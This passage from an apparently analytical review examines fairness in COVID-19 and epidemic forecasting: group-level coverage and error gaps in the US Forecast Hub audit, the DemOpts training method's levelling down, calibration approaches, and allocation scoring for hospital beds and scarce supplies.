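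The intervals could even miss the outcome in all 100 of the minority's county-weeks, and overall coverage would still be 90 per cent if they never missed in the majority's. If a group made up half of the data, its coverage would have to be at least 80 per cent for overall coverage to be 90 per cent. Overall coverage is therefore least informative about small groups.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. The forecasts used conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on people outside its training data to set the width of its intervals. The usual version guarantees that intervals contain the outcome at the stated rate across the whole population, but not within each group. Among the patients with the most severe symptoms in one dataset, 90 per cent intervals contained the outcome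 only about 83 per cent of the time, although this figure comes from just 40 visits.

Across two datasets and two models, coverage was on average 6.1 percentage points too low for groups at high clinical risk. The average shortfall across demographic groups was zero, but coverage was about 5 points too low for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points too low for the least educated. An audit by sex and race alone would have missed the largest shortfalls.

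The study's abstract reports that population-wide intervals had low coverage for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 comparisons. That figure is probably too high for this method, because according to the main text, these intervals had low coverage for 44 per cent of high-risk groups. The 57 apparently includes failures of a second method, which sets the interval width separately for each group.

A single interval width for all groups is too narrow for a group with more extreme errors, however much data there is. Setting a separate width for each group avoids this problem but requires enough past cases in every group. If the evaluator has n past errors for a group and uses the largest as the limit, a new error will stay within it with probability n/(n + 1), so 95 per cent coverage needs at least 19 cases and 90 per cent needs at least 9.

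The sizes of the gaps in Alzheimer's patients are weak evidence about epidemics, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Testing an epidemic forecast may even require more than 19 cases, because 19 consecutive weeks of one outbreak provide much less information than 19 unrelated patients.

### Inferring a group's errors from its counties

The COVID-19 hub's county forecasts covered all residents together, and there were no adequate county case counts by race to compare them with. Researchers therefore had to relate each county's forecast error to the demographic makeup of its population.

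The simplest way to group counties by race or ethnicity is to give each county one label. Smolyak and colleagues tried a majority rule, which requires a group to make up at least half of the population, and a plurality rule, which uses the largest group. A county that is 40 per cent White, 30 per cent Black and 30 per cent Hispanic is labelled "Non-White" under the majority rule and White under the plurality rule. In their largest dataset, 125 counties had no majority group, and the plurality rule labelled 79 of them White.

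Gursoy and Kakadiaris counted a county as White if its White share was above the national share of just under 60 per cent. A county that is 55 per cent White is non-White under their rule but White under both of Smolyak and colleagues' rules.

The rule used to classify counties by race or ethnicity can reverse the result of a fairness test. Smolyak and colleagues tested a simple statistical model of COVID-19 cases in April and May 2020. Its errors were lower in Hispanic counties than in White ones under the majority rule, but higher under the plurality rule. The forecasts were the same, but the plurality rule increased the number of counties classified as Hispanic from 8 to 14. Neither difference in error was statistically significant, so the data did not establish which group of counties had more accurate forecasts.

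*Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* uses a regression to relate each county's forecast error to its percentages of Black, Hispanic and Asian residents, rather than giving each county a single racial or ethnic label. This uses more of the data, because a county that is 45 per cent Hispanic isn't treated as simply White or Hispanic. The regression also controls for age, some health conditions, the state and features of the forecast.

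The audit reports its Hispanic coefficient of 1.216 as 21.6 per cent more error for each additional percentage point of Hispanic residents. That cannot be right, because a difference of 50 points would then multiply the error by more than 17,000. The coefficient makes sense if the shares run from 0 to 1, so that it compares a county with no Hispanic residents to an entirely Hispanic one. A difference of 10 points would then correspond to an increase of about 2 per cent in the square root of the error, which the regression uses, or roughly 4 per cent in the error itself.

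Controlling for the state also changes what the regression measures, because it then compares only counties within the same state. If Hispanic residents are concentrated in states with slow reporting, their forecasts may be worse for that reason, and the regression leaves out that part of the gap.

Labels and regressions can both show whether a group tends to live in counties with bad forecasts, which matters because everyone in a county shares its forecast and any resources allocated based on it. But neither method measures whether forecasts are accurate for the group's own cases. Suppose a county forecast of 100 cases is exactly right, and an official plans outreach by population, expecting 80 cases in one group and 20 in another. If each group has 50, the plan misses 30 of the second group's cases.

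Averages across counties also give a county of 5,000 residents the same weight as one of 5 million. An evaluator can instead weight each county's error by the number of group members who live there. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), an audit of a model that predicts where people will go next, similarly estimates the accuracy for a typical member of each group. The accuracy gap between White and Black users was 5.5 percentage points with postcode areas but only 3.2 points with counties. County data may therefore understate differences between neighbourhoods.

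Small groups can disappear from the analysis. Awasthi and colleagues label only 6 of 3,084 counties Asian, although Asian residents make up more than 1 per cent of the population in 1,036 of the 3,067 counties in the Forecast Hub audit. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander residents exceed 1 per cent in only 71 counties, and the audit's main analysis excluded them, along with American Indian and Alaska Native people. Data-quality rules remove more places. Smolyak and colleagues dropped 936 of 2,869 counties from one analysis because they had fewer than five deaths or an almost constant trend.

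A larger national dataset would not solve this, because the number of counties is fixed. Health departments that record race reliably could instead test forecasts against counts for the group itself.

### When some places are harder to forecast

One objection to all of these tests is that unequal errors may reflect harder prediction problems rather than a defect in the model. If infections occurred independently, even a forecaster who knew the expected number of cases in each county would typically be off by about the square root of that number. That is 20 cases, or 5 per cent, in a county where 400 are expected, and 4.5 cases, or 22 per cent, in a county where 20 are expected.

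By this standard, County A had the worse forecast in the earlier example. Its miss of 100 was five times the typical chance variation, while County B's miss of 10 was about twice the typical variation. Real infections come in clusters, so their numbers vary more than this, but small counties would still be harder to forecast in percentage terms.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make the argument formally for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient develops a disease. They show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups if the groups differ in their characteristics or risks. Equal performance is therefore an unreliable sign of fairness, even with unlimited, representative data. Their mathematics does not cover epidemic counts, but the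 example of the perfect forecaster shows that the basic point applies to counts too.

They also recommend a controlled comparison. The evaluator chooses a characteristic that might explain the gap, reweights the whole population to match the group on that characteristic, and compares their forecast errors. Suppose forecasts miss by 40 per cent in small counties and 20 per cent in large ones, whoever lives there. A group with 80 per cent of its counties small has an average error of 36 per cent, while a group with only 20 per cent small has an average of 24 per cent. Reweighting all counties so that 80 per cent are small also gives 36 per cent, so county size explains the first group's higher error.

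Such explanations do not always work. In US census survey data, Pfohl and colleagues found that people's recorded characteristics explained more of the differences in a model's performance between racial groups when it predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

A controlled comparison can also hide a model's flaws. If developers neglected small counties, forecasts might be needlessly poor in all of them, and controlling for size would remove the difference that the evaluator should notice. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this kind of failure from unavoidable difficulty. The method may also give misleading results when the data are biased.

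The best reply to the objection is that a patient who cannot get a bed because of a forecast error is harmed even if the local epidemic was hard to predict. The Forecast Hub audit accepts that more complex spread may explain some of the gaps in error it found, but it keeps equal error as its criterion because officials have used case numbers to allocate resources. Pfohl and colleagues also write that fairness depends on the effects of a policy that uses the model, not on the model alone.

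Forecasts can be less accurate in some places because those places are harder to forecast, so unequal errors alone don't show that the model is at fault. They are still a reason not to rely on its forecasts equally everywhere. If a place is inherently hard to forecast, retraining the model may not help, but officials can keep more supplies in reserve there. If the difficulty comes from hospitals reporting late, officials can improve the reporting.

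### A test protocol

An agency should choose its main measure before it sees any results, because the two-county example shows how easy it is to find a favourable one afterwards. The choice should follow from the decision:

| Decision | Main comparison between groups | What this comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Divide a fixed stock of treatment | Average percentage by which forecasts are too high or too low | Too little stock for everyone |
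| Set a hospital's spare capacity | How often admissions exceed the upper quantile | Intervals that are too wide to be useful |
| Time the start and end of restrictions | Over- and under-prediction when cases start to rise or fall | Errors in stable weeks |
| Replace the current forecast with a general model | New error divided by current error | Groups that both forecasts serve badly |

The test itself could then proceed as follows.

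1. Choose the groups, the rule for linking them to areas, and the smallest gap that would change the decision. The groups should not be limited to the most familiar ones. *Can Zero-Shot LLMs Predict Child Malnutrition?* (2026) tested a general language model, not a forecasting model, on whether children were stunted. Its accuracy was nearly the same for boys and girls but differed more by wealth and place of residence. The agency should also decide whether lower errors for a disadvantaged group count as unfair, a question that Smolyak and colleagues raise but leave open.

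2. Compare all models on the same places and weeks, using live forecasts or data vintages. Keep weeks with few or no cases, and publish the number of people in each group who live in the places that drop out.

3. For each group, report the size and direction of errors, the coverage and width of intervals, and the improvement over a baseline. Give the errors themselves as well as ratios, so that levelling down is visible.

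4. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole counties, because successive weeks in one county resemble each other. Repeat the analysis with another reasonable scale and another rule for linking groups to areas. If the result changes, publish both versions.

5. Report the unadjusted gap first, because that is the gap people experience. Then show how much of it remains after adjusting for county size and recent case counts.

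6. Repeat the test during growth, decline and quiet periods, and again each season. *Prejudiced Futures?* (2025), a paper on bias in time-series forecasting, recommends checking fairness over time because the data keep changing. If forecasts for one group are 30 per cent too low while cases rise and 30 per cent too high while they fall, the average bias could be zero even though the group was short of beds in the first period and overstaffed in the second.

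## Have forecasts been worse for some populations, and can training correct it?

COVID-19 forecasts for American counties had larger errors per resident in rural areas and where more people were Hispanic. The errors were slightly smaller where more people were Black and much smaller where more people were Asian. DemOpts, a method meant to equalise errors during training, made the forecasts worse for every group. This evidence comes from models built for COVID-19 or fitted to its case counts, so it applies only indirectly to general forecasting models.

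### The Forecast Hub audit

*Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* is the largest test, covering 36 teams' forecasts for 3,067 counties from July 2020 to October 2022. For each forecast, the researchers averaged the pinball loss over seven quantiles and divided it by the county's population. They discarded the highest 1 per cent of the results and took the square root of the rest. They then fitted the regression described earlier, which uses racial and ethnic shares, and a second regression that used urbanisation instead.

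| Comparison | Published ratio (square roots of losses) | Ratio of losses | Ratio of losses for 10 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Hispanic vs all White | 1.216 | 1.48 | 1.04 |
| All Black vs all White | 0.976 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| All Asian vs all White | 0.515 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Small-town or rural vs large metropolitan | 1.065 | 1.13 | – |
| Small or medium metropolitan vs large metropolitan | 1.027 | 1.05 | – |

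The first three rows are based on the assumption that population shares run from 0 to 1, because the paper's reading per percentage point leads to the absurd results noted earlier. The paper does not state how the shares were coded, but its standard errors are strong evidence for this assumption. A standard error shrinks as a variable's spread grows, so shares running from 0 to 100 should have much smaller standard errors than the yes-or-no variables, whose standard errors are about 0.001. The standard errors are larger, at 0.003 for the Hispanic share and 0.015 for the Asian share. Obesity and lung disease, which the researchers seem to have entered in percentage points, have standard errors that round to zero.

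Squaring the published ratios gives only approximate ratios of losses, because the square of an average square root is not quite the average loss. The paper's formula for the pinball loss has the wrong sign in one branch. Its code presumably used the correct sign, because a negative loss would have no real square root.

All five ratios are statistically significant, but the regression treats its 1.5 million observations as independent, including successive weeks in the same county, so the small difference for Black residents may be noise. Discarding the highest 1 per cent of losses makes the regression more stable, but it also removes the worst forecasts, so the main results would not show whether any group received more than its share of them.

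### Differences by horizon, period and model

Squaring a ratio and halving the difference in population share cancel out, so each published ratio for race or ethnicity is also the approximate ratio of losses between two counties whose shares differ by 50 percentage points. On that reading, a county whose Hispanic share was 50 points higher had a loss about 22 per cent higher on average.

The gap was 30 per cent for forecasts one week ahead and 17 per cent for forecasts four weeks ahead. The percentage fell mainly because the forecasts got worse for everyone, with the average loss growing by about 69 per cent between the two horizons. If the White reference group's one-week loss is 1, the gap barely changed, from about 0.30 at one week to 0.28 at four. The gap between rural and large metropolitan counties did nearly close, from 28 per cent at one week to 4 per cent at four.

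The differences changed much more over the course of the pandemic. In the first of the researchers' seven phases, a county whose share of Black residents was 50 percentage points higher had 2.1 times the loss, and the same difference in the share of Hispanic residents went with 2.0 times the loss. By the fifth phase, counties with those higher shares had lower losses, by 43 per cent for Black residents and 8 per cent for Hispanic residents. The near-parity average for Black residents therefore hides an early period when forecasts were far less accurate in counties with many Black residents.

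The researchers suggest that limited testing, inconsistent reporting and a shortage of past data may explain the early gaps. A zero-shot general model might forecast better from short records, but the audit cannot show whether its gaps would have been smaller.

The results for Asian residents are the least stable. On average, loss was 12 per cent lower in counties where the Asian share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, but in the sixth phase it was 37 per cent higher. Half of the counties were less than 0.7 per cent Asian, so these estimates depend heavily on a few counties, and the comparison with an all-Asian county extrapolates far beyond the data.

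The type of model affected these gaps less than the period did. Where the Hispanic share of residents was 50 percentage points higher, the loss was 18 per cent higher for ensembles, 19 per cent for neural networks, 21 per cent for statistical models, 24 per cent for mechanistic models and 28 per cent for simple baselines. For the same difference in share, the loss rose by 31 per cent in models without mobility data and 18.5 per cent in models with it. Rural gaps were smallest for neural networks and largest for statistical models.

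Averages for a type of model can hide large differences between models of that type. The researchers also built a dashboard that compares each model's errors in mainly Hispanic and mainly White counties. For a model from Iowa State University, the ratio of the two errors ranged from 1.17 to 4.77 across periods and horizons, while for LUcompUncertLab-VAR_3streams it stayed between 1.23 and 1.33. The paper suggests that the second model might be a better choice, but a health official in a mainly Hispanic county would also need to know which model had the smaller error there.

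### Are the models responsible for the gaps?

The baseline results suggest that the models did not cause the whole gap. The hub's baseline uses last week's count as its median forecast, so it cannot have learned a bias against Hispanic counties. If its errors per resident were larger there, the counts must have been harder to predict because of how the disease spread, how laboratories reported it, or the higher number of cases.

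Differences in case rates could explain much of the gap between populations. The audit divides errors by population and does not control for how many cases a county had per resident. If an all-Hispanic county had 48 per cent more recorded cases per resident than an all-White one, forecasts with the same percentage errors in both would produce the entire gap in the table. Tsai and colleagues note that COVID-19 hit racial and ethnic minorities in the United States especially hard, so a difference in case rates is plausible. The larger errors could still do harm even if case rates explained them.

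Smaller errors in counties with more Asian or Black residents could mean better forecasts, but they could also mean less illness or less testing. Repeating the audit with percentage errors would help distinguish better forecasts from the other two explanations.

An earlier version of the audit, *Auditing the Fairness of COVID-19 Forecast Hub’s Case Prediction Models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024), put more emphasis on a general disadvantage for minorities. It labelled counties by their main racial or ethnic group, controlled for age when comparing them, and reported that higher errors were often associated with minority groups, whichever way it linked counties to race. The 2025 version added controls for state and health, and its average results show a disadvantage only for the Hispanic share. Its abstract still describes minority groups as "often" having higher errors, which is true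 of some periods but a poor summary of the averages.

### Small counties

Other evaluations support the finding that forecasts were worse in less populated places. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues divided counties into five groups by population and compared each model with the hub's baseline. Most models did worse relative to the baseline in less populous counties, but the hub's ensemble had about the same advantage over the baseline in all five groups. The ensemble's result fits the audit, in which the baselines and the ensembles had similar rural gaps.

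Small counties may also have fewer forecasts to combine. White, McCorvie and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*, examined forecasts of the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital in 55 counties. The state's ensemble was less accurate in less populous counties, partly because fewer models covered them. A simple model that assumed cases would keep growing at their current rate ranked fourth overall but first in 12 counties. If the state had used only the top-ranked model overall, those 12 counties would have received a less accurate forecast than the simple model's.

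A general model could help fill such gaps, since it can forecast for any county with a usable time series. But if it became the only model available in small counties, their "ensemble" would be a single forecast, while large counties would still have the protection of several.

### Models that used phone data

Race is not the only relevant characteristic. Erfani and Frias-Martinez (2022), in *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models*, tested two simple models that predicted county cases in 2020 from past cases and SafeGraph data on travel between counties. One was a linear regression, and the other was a version of ARIMA with mobility as an extra input. The researchers calculated each county's average percentage error and its rank correlation with the county's characteristics:

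| County characteristic | Regression, 1 day ahead | Regression, 7 days | ARIMA, 1 day | ARIMA, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| Smartphone ownership | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Population | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Share with a degree | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Rurality | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Median age | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

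Errors tended to be larger in poorer, older, less educated and more rural counties, but the correlations are weak. The strongest, 0.21, accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the counties' error ranks. The characteristics also overlap, and the study does not separate them. Small case counts could explain part of the rural result.

Erfani and Frias-Martinez argue that biased mobility data are probably part of the cause, because both models showed the same pattern. The comparison cannot establish this, because both models also used the same case counts and neither had a version without mobility data. In the Forecast Hub audit, models with mobility data had smaller gaps, which is some evidence against this explanation. Erfani and Frias-Martinez also state that the two models did worse in Black communities, but their published correlations do not include race.

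### An experiment with missing cases

A simulation can include the infections that audits based on reported cases leave out. In *Amplification of Demographic Bias in Epidemiological Forecasting*, an honours thesis at Emory University, Cai (2025) added artificial underreporting to a simulated epidemic and to real COVID-19 counts from Georgia. The underreporting varied with age, income, gender and education. Cai then tested three models: ARIMA, a neural network that links neighbouring regions, and a neural network based on the equations of a mechanistic model.

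Relative error was consistently higher where underreporting was greater, while absolute error tended to be higher where reporting was more complete. Cai also found that the effect of the bias compounded over several forecast steps, and concluded that the models amplify this bias. Because Cai controlled the underreporting in the experiment, differences between real communities cannot explain its effect.

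It is harder to show that a model amplifies bias than that it has a larger error, though. Even a perfect forecast of reported cases leaves out unreported infections, so a model has amplified the bias only if its forecasts undercount infections by more than the reports do.

The compounding seems to conflict with the Forecast Hub audit, in which proportional gaps shrank at longer horizons. Both results could be right, because the audit could compare forecasts only with reported cases, while Cai also had the complete counts.

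### General models remain untested

None of these studies includes a general forecasting model, so the fairness of such models in epidemic forecasting should count as untested.

The test would not be difficult. Researchers could give a model such as Chronos-2 the county counts that were available on each past date and apply the same regressions to its zero-shot forecasts. They would also need to check that its pretraining data did not include those counts.

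### How DemOpts changes training

Developers can try to reduce unequal errors during training instead of measuring them afterwards. *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization* (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a neural network that forecasts a county's daily COVID-19 cases from past cases, SafeGraph mobility data and the county's racial and ethnic composition. Its method, DemOpts, adds two steps to ordinary training.

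1. Compute the pinball loss L for each forecast, averaged over seven quantiles, as usual.
2. Fit a regression of these losses on the share of each racial or ethnic group in the county and on the forecast horizon. For each group j, this gives a coefficient β and a p-value, which measures how easily chance could explain the association.
3. Increase the loss for every group whose p-value is below 0.005, and train the network on the adjusted loss:

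$$L_{adj} = L\left(1 + \sum_{j:\,p_j<0.005} |\beta_j|\,D_j\right)$$

Here D is the group's share of the county's population. Suppose only the Hispanic share has a significant coefficient, and it is 0.5. A loss of 2 becomes 2 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 2.6 in a county that is 60 per cent Hispanic, and 2.1 in one that is 10 per cent Hispanic. Training therefore gives more weight to forecast errors in the first county.

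The vertical bars around β remove its sign, so DemOpts adds the same penalty whether a group's errors are unusually high or unusually low. The network can reduce the penalty by weakening the association between errors and demographics. It can do this by improving forecasts for the group with high errors or by worsening them for the group with low errors, and the formula does not favour the first way.

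### Every group got worse forecasts

Awasthi and colleagues trained the network on data from March to October 2020 and tested it on 49 days that autumn, with forecasts up to 50 days ahead. They labelled each county by its largest group. The losses are per 1,000 residents:

| Largest group | Counties | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, DemOpts | Change | Ratio to White, ordinary | Ratio to White, DemOpts |
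|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6 | 0.482 | 1.741 | +261% | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Black | 127 | 0.600 | 1.015 | +69% | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Hispanic | 126 | 2.784 | 3.597 | +29% | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| White | 2,825 | 2.546 | 3.192 | +25% | 1 | 1 |

With ordinary training, Asian and Black counties had much lower losses than White counties. DemOpts raised the losses of all three groups, but the Asian and Black losses rose by a larger proportion, which brought their ratios to the White loss closer to 1. Hispanic counties had the highest loss with ordinary training, and DemOpts increased both that loss and its ratio to the White loss.

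The paper's measure of the gap is the distance of each ratio from 1. On this measure, DemOpts reduced the gap by 44 per cent for Asian counties, from 0.811 to 0.454, and by 11 per cent for Black counties, from 0.764 to 0.681. For Hispanic counties, the gap grew from 0.093 to about 0.13. The paper's discussion gives reductions of 69.4 per cent for Asian counties and 23 per cent for Black counties, which do not match its results.

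Measured in cases per 1,000 residents, the gap with White counties narrowed only for Asian counties. It grew from 1.95 to 2.18 for Black counties and from 0.24 to 0.41 for Hispanic counties. The gap for Black counties therefore narrowed only when measured as a ratio.

The evidence for Asian counties is especially weak. The paper calls the six counties "majority" Asian, but as Abrar and colleagues point out, no American county is more than half Asian. After DemOpts, Asian counties still had little more than half the loss of White ones. The paper treats this as parity because the difference was no longer statistically significant, but with only six Asian counties, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

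The paper's pairwise comparisons also don't match its average losses. In the pairwise comparisons, the DemOpts loss is 0.19 lower in Hispanic counties than in White ones, but in the averages it is 0.41 higher. The difference between Asian and White counties is 0.96 in the pairwise comparisons and 1.45 in the averages. The conclusions about statistical parity are based on the pairwise figures, so they need checking. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge the overall increase in losses, which is a separate result.

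### The levelling-down objection

The objection to levelling down (making better-served groups worse off to achieve equality) is that it benefits nobody. If it makes a Black county's forecast less accurate, that county may prepare too few beds, without giving any Hispanic or White county more beds.

DemOpts is an extreme case because even the group with the worst forecasts lost accuracy. It did not improve forecasts for Hispanic counties at the expense of those for White counties, a trade-off someone might accept.

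Awasthi and colleagues defend the result as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which earlier research has also found. They suggest that biased data for Asian and Black counties may make fair predictions harder. They call the losses only "slightly larger", which is hard to reconcile with an increase of 261 per cent for one group and about 26 per cent for the average county. Their defence also depends on the disputed assumption that error parity is worth the larger losses.

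A better argument for equal errors is that when counties compete for a fixed stock of supplies, an accurate forecast for one county can put another at a disadvantage. Suppose two counties will each have 100 cases, but the forecasts are 100 for the first and 80 for the second. An official who divides 90 courses of treatment in proportion to the forecasts gives them 50 and 40. If the first forecast were also 80, it would be less accurate, but each county would get its fair share of 45.

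But a forecast of 120 for the first county would also make the errors equal, at 20 cases each. The official would then give the counties 54 and 36 courses, a worse division than before. DemOpts equalises the size of the losses without requiring the errors to be in the same direction, so it cannot guarantee the benefit this argument relies on.

Whether the other methods in the same experiment succeeded depends on the goal. One, which trains a shared network together with separate networks for each group, reduced the loss in all four groups, though by less than 1 per cent. It left the ratios almost unchanged, so it did poorly on error parity. Another nearly equalised errors between Hispanic and White counties, but it did this by raising the loss by 6 per cent in Hispanic counties and 16 per cent in White counties.

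The ranking changes completely if the goal is to minimise the loss of the worst-served group. That loss was 2.776 for the method with separate networks, 2.784 for ordinary training and 3.597 for DemOpts, the highest of the five approaches tested. Error parity is useful in an audit because it shows where to look for a problem. As a training goal, it needs at least one further condition, such as a rule that no group's loss may exceed its loss under ordinary training.

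This experiment covers one network, one disease and seven weeks, so it does not prove that training for parity always levels down. Developers could also apply the penalty only to groups with higher errors than the reference group, so that training would no longer reward worsening forecasts that are already good. This might still reduce accuracy for other groups, but it could improve forecasts for the worst-served group.

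### Better data

DemOpts works only during training, so it cannot be used when a general model is applied zero-shot. Three other approaches can be used in that case, although none of the studies here compares them with DemOpts.

One way to correct the disparity is to improve the data. If forecasts are poor because a county's laboratories report late or erratically, more reliable reporting would help every model, and no group would have to lose accuracy. Researchers can also estimate the missing cases before giving the counts to a model, an approach that Awasthi and colleagues mention as an alternative to their own.

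However, better data can make a fairness score look worse. Suppose more testing raises the share of infections detected in a district from 25 to 50 per cent, so that weekly reports rise from 250 to 500. If forecasts still miss by 20 per cent, the average error doubles from 50 cases to 100. The error per resident also doubles, so the district seems worse served even though officials know much more about its epidemic. This is consistent with Cai's finding that absolute errors tended to be higher where reporting was more complete. An agency that judged a testing programme by whether errors per resident were equal across districts could cancel a good programme.

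### Sharing information between areas

A small county's counts are noisy, and its neighbours' counts can help to separate a real trend from chance. Lopez and colleagues suggest using trends in neighbouring counties or the nearest city. A hierarchical model does this by estimating a county's growth rate as a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{local rate} + (1-w) \times \text{regional rate}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

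Here τ is the standard deviation of true growth rates between counties, and σ is the standard error of the county's own estimate. Suppose cases seem to be growing by 40 per cent a week in a small county and by 20 per cent in its region. If τ is 10 percentage points and σ is 20, then w is 0.2 and the estimate is 24 per cent. In a large county with the same growth rates but a σ of 5, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 36 per cent. The method therefore helps most where local data are weakest, and it does not require worse forecasts for any other county.

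The method can fail when a county really does differ from its neighbours. If an outbreak has started among farm workers in the small county and cases there are growing by 40 per cent, the method will treat much of that growth as noise. This could hurt minority communities in particular when their working conditions or contacts differ from those of the surrounding region. Choosing neighbours by similar housing or employment might work better than choosing them by distance. Tsai and colleagues also warn that hierarchical models are hard to build with limited data.

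A user of Chronos-2 could run forecasts for small counties with and without joint forecasting and compare the two, looking separately at counties whose outbreaks started before their neighbours'.

### Calibrating each group separately

The third approach corrects the forecasts after the model produces them. If past forecasts for rural counties were on average 20 per cent too low, the user can divide new forecasts by 0.8. If the intervals contained the outcome too rarely, the user can widen them for those counties alone. This approach suits general models well because it needs only past forecasts and outcomes. It also leaves the forecasts for other groups unchanged, so it avoids levelling down.

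However, a rural hospital with a correct but very wide forecast interval may have to keep more beds empty than an urban one.

Corrections can also go out of date quickly. In the Forecast Hub audit, the gap associated with Black residents went from more than double the loss in one phase to 43 per cent less loss in another. Suppose a model's forecasts for a group are 20 per cent too low while cases rise, and the user learns to divide them by 0.8. If the forecasts become 20 per cent too high when cases start to fall, the same correction makes them 50 per cent too high. Intervals have a similar problem. Lopez and colleagues found that 95 per cent intervals contained the outcome less than half the time when the big COVID-19 waves were growing, so an interval width learned in a quiet period would have been far too narrow.

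Users can partly avoid this by updating the correction every week and giving recent errors more weight, although a small group may then have too few recent errors to learn from. Defining the groups by something closer to the cause, such as county size or reporting delay, may also work better. A correction for slow reporting would help a Hispanic county with slow laboratories without changing the forecasts for one with fast laboratories.

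## How can a forecast cause harm when it guides an intervention?

A wrong forecast does harm only when somebody acts on it, and how much depends on the action. A forecast that is 20 per cent too low may do no harm in a public bulletin, but it can leave patients without beds if a hospital uses it to set staffing. The evidence in this section comes from COVID-19 forecasts, clinical prediction models and models of livestock disease. It doesn't cover general forecasting models, although the planning rules apply to any forecast.

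### How many beds to prepare

Suppose a hospital manager has to decide how many beds to staff next week. An unused bed costs 1 unit, mostly in wages, and a missing bed costs 9. The manager has planned x beds and is considering one more. If F(x) is the probability that x beds will be enough, the extra bed will stand empty with probability F(x), and a patient will need it with probability 1 − F(x). It is worth adding as long as

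$$9\,(1-F(x)) > 1 \times F(x)$$

The two sides are equal when F(x) = 0.9, so the manager should plan for the 0.9 quantile. In general, if each missing bed causes a loss of u and each unused bed causes a loss of o, the right quantile is u/(u + o).

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule as 1 − C/L, where C is the cost of providing a bed and L is the loss when a patient lacks one. With C = 1 and L = 10, the answer is again 0.9. L is 10 rather than 9 because the hospital pays for every bed it provides, so a missing bed causes a loss of 10 but saves 1, for a net loss of 9.

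The pinball loss for the 0.9 quantile has the same ratio of nine to one. The weighted interval score (WIS) averages over many ratios, including some no hospital would choose. At the 0.1 quantile, for example, an empty bed counts as nine times worse than a missing one. A manager who plans for the 0.9 quantile should therefore check the model's record at that quantile as well as its overall score.

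A similar rule applies to warnings. Suppose cancelling planned operations does 1 unit of harm but prevents 10 units if a surge comes. The hospital should cancel whenever the probability of a surge is above 0.1. When the probability is only just above 0.1, nearly nine out of ten cancellations will prove unnecessary, but cancelling still does less harm on average than going ahead. If cancelling prevents only half the harm from a surge, the threshold rises to 0.2.

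### Who pays for each kind of mistake

The forecast does not provide the cost ratio, and the people who choose that ratio may not bear the consequences of both errors. Empty beds appear in the hospital's budget, while a missed surge mostly hurts patients and the staff who have to treat them in corridors. A manager who worries mainly about the budget might treat a missing bed as only three times as bad as an unused one. The rule then gives the 0.75 quantile, and the hospital runs short in 25 per cent of weeks instead of 10.

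False alarms harm patients too, because hospitals may postpone operations for a surge that never comes. Interventions can also burden some people more than others, and *Model-Based Policymaking* (Boden and McKendrick, 2017) gives an international example. Modellers of avian influenza have proposed containing an outbreak at its source through mass culling of poultry, antiviral drugs and quarantine. The whole world would benefit, but vulnerable people in low-income countries would probably bear most of the burden. An average benefit for the whole population would not show this inequality.

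Unequal coverage can cause more harm in some places than others, without anyone choosing this. Suppose a model's stated 0.9 quantile covers 90 per cent of outcomes in cities but only 75 per cent in rural areas. If every hospital plans for that quantile, city hospitals run short in 10 per cent of weeks and rural hospitals in 25 per cent, or about 5 weeks a year compared with 13.

The rural hospitals are in effect planning for the true 0.75 quantile, which would be right if a missing bed were three times as bad as an unused one. The agency is therefore treating a missing rural bed as a third as bad as a missing urban one, although it applies the same rule everywhere. A missing bed may actually do more harm in rural areas, because the next hospital is usually further away.

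### Dividing a fixed supply

An agency with too few supplies cannot stock every place for the 0.9 quantile of forecast demand. To minimise total unmet need, it should give every place the same probability of running short. Suppose state A has a 30 per cent chance of running out of a drug and state B has a 10 per cent chance. An extra course sent to A is three times as likely as one sent to B to reach a patient who would otherwise go without, so the agency should move courses from B to A until the probabilities match.

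Gerding and colleagues use this rule to score forecasts. They work out the allocation a forecast implies, count the unmet need that would have followed, and subtract the part that was unavoidable with the limited supplies. A lower score is better, and 0 means that perfect knowledge would not have reduced the total unmet need.

The earlier example of two counties showed that more accurate forecasts can lead to a less fair division. They can also leave more need unmet. Suppose two states each turn out to need 100 courses and the agency has 180. If uncertainty is proportional to the forecast in each state, the agency should divide the courses in proportion to the forecasts:

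| Model | Forecasts | Average error | Allocation | Avoidable unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 and 60 | 40 | 90 and 90 | 0 |
| B | 120 and 80 | 20 | 108 and 72 | 8 |

Model A's forecasts are far too low in both states, but they get the states' relative needs right. Model B's forecasts are closer in each state, but allocating by them would send 8 courses to a state that cannot use them. The best model depends on the decision, though, and model A would be a much worse guide for a hospital planning its own beds.

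Gerding and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts. They scored predictions of daily COVID-19 admissions, made 14 days ahead during the Omicron wave, as if officials had been dividing 15,000 units of a resource among the states and each admission needed one unit. These are some of the results for 3 January 2022, with lower scores better in both columns:

| Method | Avoidable unmet need | Mean WIS |
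|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 |
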